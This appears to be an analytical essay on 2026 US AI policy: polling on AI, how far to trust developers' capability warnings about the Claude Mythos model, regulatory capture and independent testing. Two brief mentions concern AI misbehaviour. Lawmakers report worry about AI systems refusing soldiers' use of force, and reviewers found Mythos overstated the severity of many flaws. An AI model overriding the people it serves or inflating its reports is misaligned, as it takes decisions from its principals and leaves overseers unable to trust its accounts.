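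Neither study extends to April 2026, but there is an anecdote from that month. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion of AI on 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems refusing to let soldiers use lethal force. Members were clearly anxious, but none of these three worries was about the danger Anthropic had described.

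A count of AI mentions in Congress and the press before and after 7 April would be better evidence, though it would still need careful interpretation because the March leak and the Treasury's meeting with banks also made news.

### Public opinion before and after April 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American opinion. The centre questioned 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part in both surveys, so differences in who was asked cannot explain most of the change between them.

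| Answer | Feb.–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. The other two changes could be due to chance, although support for more regulation could have risen by up to seven points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked people how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% before the announcement and 76% after it. Mythos may have dominated discussion in Washington without most Americans noticing more AI news than before.

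This comparison does not isolate the effect of the announcement either. Trump's executive order and the export ban on Anthropic's models also came between the surveys, and everyone surveyed lived through the same events, so there was no control group. The results make a large, lasting change in opinion unlikely, but a brief rise in alarm in April could have faded by June, as Downs would expect. If a polling firm happened to be interviewing people in the first half of April, comparing those it reached just before the announcement with those it reached just after would be a much stronger test.

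The data centre result adds to the evidence that voters turned against the industry for their own reasons. If the Mythos warning had caused that opposition, people would probably also have become more pessimistic about AI in general, but they did not.

### What "too fast" means

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans described AI's development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted the poll in September, the month Amodei published his first essay on slowing development. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

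This majority predates the year's warnings, so they did not create it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, for 17 to 23 February. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in a July 2023 poll for a think tank that favours caution, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents in 2025 wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower.

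Polls that ask different questions do not reliably show small changes in opinion. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, about 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, which would make September's 64% look like a fall. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said the same, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Together, these polls show a stable majority and no clear trend.

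Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. But Gallup compared 2026 with earlier years, so the decline may have begun before April. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported on 30 March that 51% of Americans already thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

People who answer "too fast" do not necessarily fear what the developers fear. In a mid-May CBS News poll (2026), 65% of respondents expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the country. A truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He and Amodei could both answer "too fast" but want quite different laws.

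### Opinions and priorities

In the September poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so their answers show what they want from AI policy but not whether they care about it more than prices or health care, or whether it would affect their vote.

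Some of these opinions may not be very firm. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, a third of respondents were not sure. Voters also have difficulty voting on an issue if the parties look alike, and the September poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, though some of them probably disapprove of his performance on most issues.

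Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press in December that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the public was more engaged. Annenberg's figures don't show engagement growing between winter and summer, but it may have grown in the autumn, after the break-ins and during the election campaign.

### Officials whom surveys do not reach

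Most Americans wanted slower AI development when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when he cancelled the signing in May 2026, and when he signed the new order twelve days later. Because public opinion changed so little, it cannot by itself explain why the government acted when it did. It may still have made the order less risky for Trump to sign, or helped the advisers who wanted one.

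A small group of people decided what went into that order, and none of these studies sampled them. An average effect across 7,300 state offices is weak evidence of how Vance or Bessent reacts to a confidential briefing, which differs greatly from an unsolicited email. Researchers could not have randomly chosen which cabinet members were briefed. In May, a few phone calls to one man stopped the signing, and no survey could have predicted those calls. For executive orders, the main evidence has to come from drafts, dates and the accounts of those involved.

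Experiments and polls are more informative about legislatures, which have many members who answer to voters. Any federal AI law in 2027 would have to pass Congress. Researchers could test how its members respond to a real capability warning, using an experiment like the one Schiff and Schiff ran with state legislators in 2021.

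## Warnings from companies that stand to gain

Most of the capability warnings of 2026 came from companies that sell the models they were warning about. Legislators have to decide how far to believe such warnings, because the company usually knows its model better than anyone else but may profit if people are frightened.

A warning is weak evidence if the company would issue it whether or not it were true. This can happen even if nobody is lying. A company whose staff expect danger everywhere will raise many false alarms, so officials will learn little from any one of its warnings.

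### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not.

Out of 1,000 such models, the developer would warn about 270 of the 300 dangerous ones and 420 of the 700 harmless ones. Only 270 of its 690 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 30% to 39%.

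Now suppose a false warning would harm the developer so much that it warns about only 20% of harmless models, or 140 instead of 420. Of its 410 warnings, 270 are correct, so the estimate rises to 66%. Its warnings are more reliable because it issues fewer false ones, even though it is no better at spotting danger.

An independent test helps even more. Suppose the official has heard only the weak warning, and the model then takes a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Among the 690 models with warnings, the test flags 216 dangerous ones and 42 harmless ones, so a positive result raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 39% to 84%. A negative result lowers it to about 13%.

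Without the warning, the same positive test would have raised the estimate from 30% to 77%, so the weak warning adds only about seven points. The 84% estimate assumes that the tester and the developer make unrelated mistakes. If the tester relied on the developer's data, both could be wrong for the same reason, and the estimate would be too high.

### Costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or acts for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down or breaks its word. It describes four kinds:

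- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when someone pays for a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing checks on a system.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does next.

The last two kinds come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of credibility in international relations. CSET's example from the AI industry was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The report treated the delay as an installment cost that showed the company was willing to avoid a race.

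CSET was mainly interested in intentions, such as whether a company will keep a promise. A capability warning is a claim about a fact, so the test is slightly different and depends on how much more the company would lose if the warning were false. If a company would lose more than it could gain from a false warning, but less than it could gain from a true one, it will issue a warning only when it has something real to report. Officials learn nothing about the danger from a sacrifice that would be just as large if the warning were false.

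CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official may see a withheld product as a sacrifice when the company needed the delay anyway.

### Did holding Mythos back cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic's supporters treated its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a costly signal. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes at length the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who called it "quite a costly one for them". He thought a general release could have pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It had already grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April, so a large loss of sales was at least plausible.

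This argument assumes that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the extra customers. In a draft post that leaked in March, Anthropic wrote that the model was very expensive to run and that the company would have to make it "much more efficient" before any general release, according to The Information. Nobody had yet accused Anthropic of hiding a shortage. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, said he shared the company's worry about misuse but thought it probably lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely. Anthropic insisted that its only motive was safety, according to *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026).

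If Whaling was right, withholding the model cost Anthropic much less than Wiblin supposed. It may still have cost something, because Anthropic could have sold the scarce product to whoever would pay most.

Anthropic also gave its partners up to $100 million in usage credits. That was a little over one day of its revenue, which was running at $30 billion a year, and providing the service would presumably have cost it less than the list price. The credits are a good example of a reducible cost, because partners who used them up would start paying five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working closely with large firms in this way "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world".

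Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Investors valued it at about $380 billion when it announced Mythos and at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The November offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

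These sums show that the people who approved the warning had a great deal to gain from impressing investors, but not that the warning raised the price. Investors had good reason to pay more for Anthropic even if they ignored what it said about hacking. Its revenue had more than tripled in the months before the announcement, and revenue for the nine months to September was roughly 13 times that of a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

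The timing of the general release does not show either whether Anthropic had been waiting for cheaper computing, new safeguards or both. The company released Fable 5 in June, just over a week after filing confidentially for its share offering, and charged 60% less per token than it had for Mythos Preview. A company that had been waiting for cheaper computing would have done the same. But Fable 5 also had new safeguards, and Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) that the company released the model when it did because it was confident in them.

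On balance, the restriction was a weaker signal than Anthropic's supporters claimed. The company took a bigger risk by making claims that others could check. Some of its partners make the operating systems and browsers in which it claimed to have found flaws, and they would have known within weeks if the flaws did not exist. That main claim later held up. Anthropic had less to lose by overstating details, and outside reviewers did find that Mythos had rated many flaws as more serious than they were.

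### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using the announcement as advertising. He compared it to building a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman also stood to gain, since he ran OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which was already planning a similar limited release for a security product of its own.

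In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further and recommended discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent has verified them. To him, Mythos looked like steady progress, because Anthropic had already reported more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities found by its previous model, and Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor.

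Newport also cited the head of Hugging Face and the security researcher Stanislav Fort as if each had separately shown that small models could find the same flaws. A reader pointed out that both were describing Fort's experiment, so Newport, a sceptic, had counted one source twice.

Claims also became stronger as people repeated them. Wiblin told his audience that Mythos could turn a Firefox flaw into a serious attack 72% of the time. *Against Credulous AI Hype* explains that the test used a version of the browser without some of its defences, and that the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two particular flaws, a result Wiblin did not mention to his audience.

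Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treated the June release as proof that the original alarm was hype. That conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic had promised from the start to work on safeguards that would allow a wider release. The export ban three days later suggests that at least some officials still considered the model dangerous.

Newport's rule is sensible for a newspaper reader but too strict for a government. In the worked example, following it would mean treating 39% as 30% until a test result arrived. A reader loses nothing by waiting, but an official may need to arrange the test, warn hospitals or find staff, all of which are worth starting at 39% if the possible harm is large enough.

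### The capture argument

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. A firm may want the state to keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes for its product, and it can offer politicians votes and money in return. The public loses, but each person loses too little to organise against the regulation.

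One standard example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carriers (Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026).

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because legal sellers would have to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers quietly profited.

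In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, in effect casting the company as both Baptist and bootlegger. He repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that companies slow down together under outside supervision. According to Townhall, Sacks dismissed the companies' case for antitrust relief as cover for a cartel. He also said METR, the testing group Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

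Like Sacks, the Townhall column objects that the fixed cost of audits weighs most on small companies. It adds that liability for damage grows with what a product does, and that Amodei's essay did not mention liability. Looking for such omissions is a fair way to check for self-interest, because a company that only wanted safety might be expected to suggest some measures that would hurt it most. Amodei's November plan did include one such measure. It would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales, which would mainly affect the few companies at the frontier.

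Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the proposed auditors would come from a movement that Anthropic's founders and investors helped build and fund. Shared donors are a reasonable ground for suspicion and a good reason for government to choose the evaluators itself. But both columns are partisan, and neither identifies a test result that an evaluator changed to suit Anthropic.

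The worry also appears on the left. In the New Republic article *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. He also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for instance, described superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

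This is good evidence that the fear of AI was not invented to sell shares. It is much weaker support for any particular warning or law, because the researchers answered a question about the long-term future, not about whether Mythos could break into a bank. A company can also believe its own warnings and still prefer the remedy that hurts its competitors, so sincerity does not fully answer Yandle.

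### Who got the rules they wanted?

If Anthropic's warnings were a strategy for capturing the federal government, the strategy had mostly failed by December 2026.

| Measure | Who wanted it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety disclosure law | Anthropic; OpenAI welcomed the final version | In force since January 2026 |
| Mandatory federal safety rules | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not adopted |
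| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Anthropic | Bills under negotiation |
| Permission to sell advanced chips to China | Nvidia | Granted in December 2025 |
| No review process that could delay American models | Sacks and his allies | Signing cancelled in May; maximum access period then cut from 90 days to 30 |

People who wanted fewer restrictions had the clearest successes. Stigler's theory applies to them too, because a company can benefit from shaping a rule to be weak as well as to exclude others. The phone calls that stopped the May signing are a better example of private influence over federal AI policy than anything Anthropic achieved with a public warning.

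California is the main exception. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had lobbied for the state to treat companies that met federal or European standards as compliant, and it welcomed the signed law as a step towards a common national approach.

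Capture theory would predict a law that was easy for Anthropic and hard for small competitors. The law fits the first part of that prediction fairly well, because Anthropic already published most of what it requires. But small competitors are exempt from the fullest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits, the measure that critics say favours large firms.

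Outcomes can't reveal motives, of course. An attempt at capture that fails is still an attempt, and the politics could change in 2027.

The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic, since they probably made the June ban on foreign access more likely, and the ban took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. But a loss makes a warning more credible only if the company expected it when it issued the warning, and there is little sign that Anthropic foresaw the ban. CSET notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly".

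Anthropic said the Defense Department's supply chain designation had killed deals, according to a headline in The Information. The dispute was over contract terms and began before the Mythos announcement. It suggests that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle, but it is only slight evidence about whether its claims about Mythos were accurate.

The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better candidate for a costly signal. The company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and investors had bought them expecting rapid growth. Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion on computing, according to Anews, so lost time was expensive. The delay makes Amodei's stated worry about the pace of development more believable, though it was short enough that Anthropic could still hope to keep its position among competitors.

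### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

Some companies warn about their competitors. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its models on the outputs of American ones. On 23 February, Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

The technique is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and it can transfer the model's abilities without its safeguards.

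Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or roughly 1%. The volume alone does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

Anthropic stood to gain more directly from this warning than from the one about Mythos. It was accusing its competitors, and it used the episode to argue for tighter chip controls, which would hold them back. The main evidence was in its own account records, which outsiders could not inspect. OpenAI's similar report adds some support, but less than one from a disinterested source would, because both companies wanted the same thing.

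The White House nevertheless repeated the accusation. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers and to explore ways to hold those responsible to account. China rejected the accusation. Kratsios said the government had its own information, which would support the charge much better than the companies' word alone, but he did not publish it.

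The same administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic and resisting most of its requests for regulation. It probably accepted this warning more readily because the warning supported its existing goal of staying ahead of China and put no new duty on American companies. The memo itself imposed no penalty on the accused companies.

### How audiences judge interested sources

Psychologists have studied this problem since the early Cold War. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They credited an article on nuclear submarines, for example, either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trusted sources changed many more opinions. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim but no longer connected it with its source.

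Later researchers found that this delayed effect is most likely when people learn the source after reading the message. If it applies to officials, a legislator who rightly discounts a company's claim at first may repeat it as fact two months later.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) tested how persuasive speakers are when they argue against their own interest. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he called for weaker courts, but when he called for stronger ones he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor, or more so.

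People disagree about which of these positions an AI company is in when it issues a warning. If the warning frightens customers away, the company is like the criminal who wants stronger courts, and its warning deserves more trust. If the warning attracts investors, the company is arguing for its own benefit. Much of the dispute over Mythos was about this question, and the answer may vary with the audience. A corporate security chief might want to buy the model that Anthropic described, while a voter might want to ban it.

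### False alarms

Repeated warnings could also become less persuasive. Critics of the Mythos announcement often brought up GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld in 2019 and later released. In the worked example, if officials came to believe that a company would warn about 90% of harmless models as well as 90% of dangerous ones, its next warning would not change their estimate of a 30% chance that the model was dangerous.

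The best evidence about such fatigue comes from tornado warnings, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a history of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American Southeast and found that the actual false alarm rate in their counties did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Casualties are a more reliable measure than people's reports of their own behaviour, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties.

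AI warnings are harder to evaluate than tornado warnings. People know by the end of the day whether a tornado came, but an uneventful year after an AI warning could mean either that the warning helped prevent harm or that it was exaggerated.

### Companies that hide danger

Officials who are too suspicious of warnings can make the opposite mistake and treat silence as evidence of safety. With the first set of numbers in the worked example, an official should lower their estimate from 30% to about 10% when a developer says nothing. That is reasonable only if developers usually report the dangers they find, because silence from a company that would keep quiet about a real danger is not evidence of safety.

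*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, describes how American tobacco companies kept quiet for decades about the harm of smoking. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first federal warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking might be hazardous. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

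By the late 1960s, the oil industry's trade association had commissioned research that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. Exxon's scientists later modelled the warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They argue that companies with private knowledge of a risk may play it down, so someone independent should verify the companies' safety claims. Independent checks would be just as useful against exaggerated alarm, which the historical cases Bommasani and colleagues use do not cover. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach was far less serious than anything the tobacco companies did, but it shows that AI developers do not always volunteer bad news promptly.

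Governments should limit their punishment of exaggerated warnings. Penalizing companies for knowingly false claims would make the remaining warnings more believable, but penalizing them for every mistaken warning would encourage them to say nothing until they were certain. By then, a dangerous model might already be in use.

### Letting independent testers announce first

Some commentators on the Mythos dispute proposed that the developer arrange tests and partnerships quietly, and that a body such as UK AISI publish its findings before the company ran any publicity. The public would then see the stronger evidence first. The change would also remove much of the marketing benefit, so a company that still wanted to report a danger would have a less obvious commercial reason to do so.

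The proposal has practical problems. News of Mythos leaked in March, and a company that refused to comment until testers had finished would have left rumours unanswered. Testers also see only what developers show them. UK AISI's tests of Mythos, for instance, could not confirm Anthropic's count of unpublished flaws. Critics who distrust the developers have also begun to distrust the evaluators, as Sacks's comments on METR show. A public institute with its own budget and the power to demand access would answer that objection better than a charity that shares donors with the company it tests.

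For Mythos, the delay would have been short. UK AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement.
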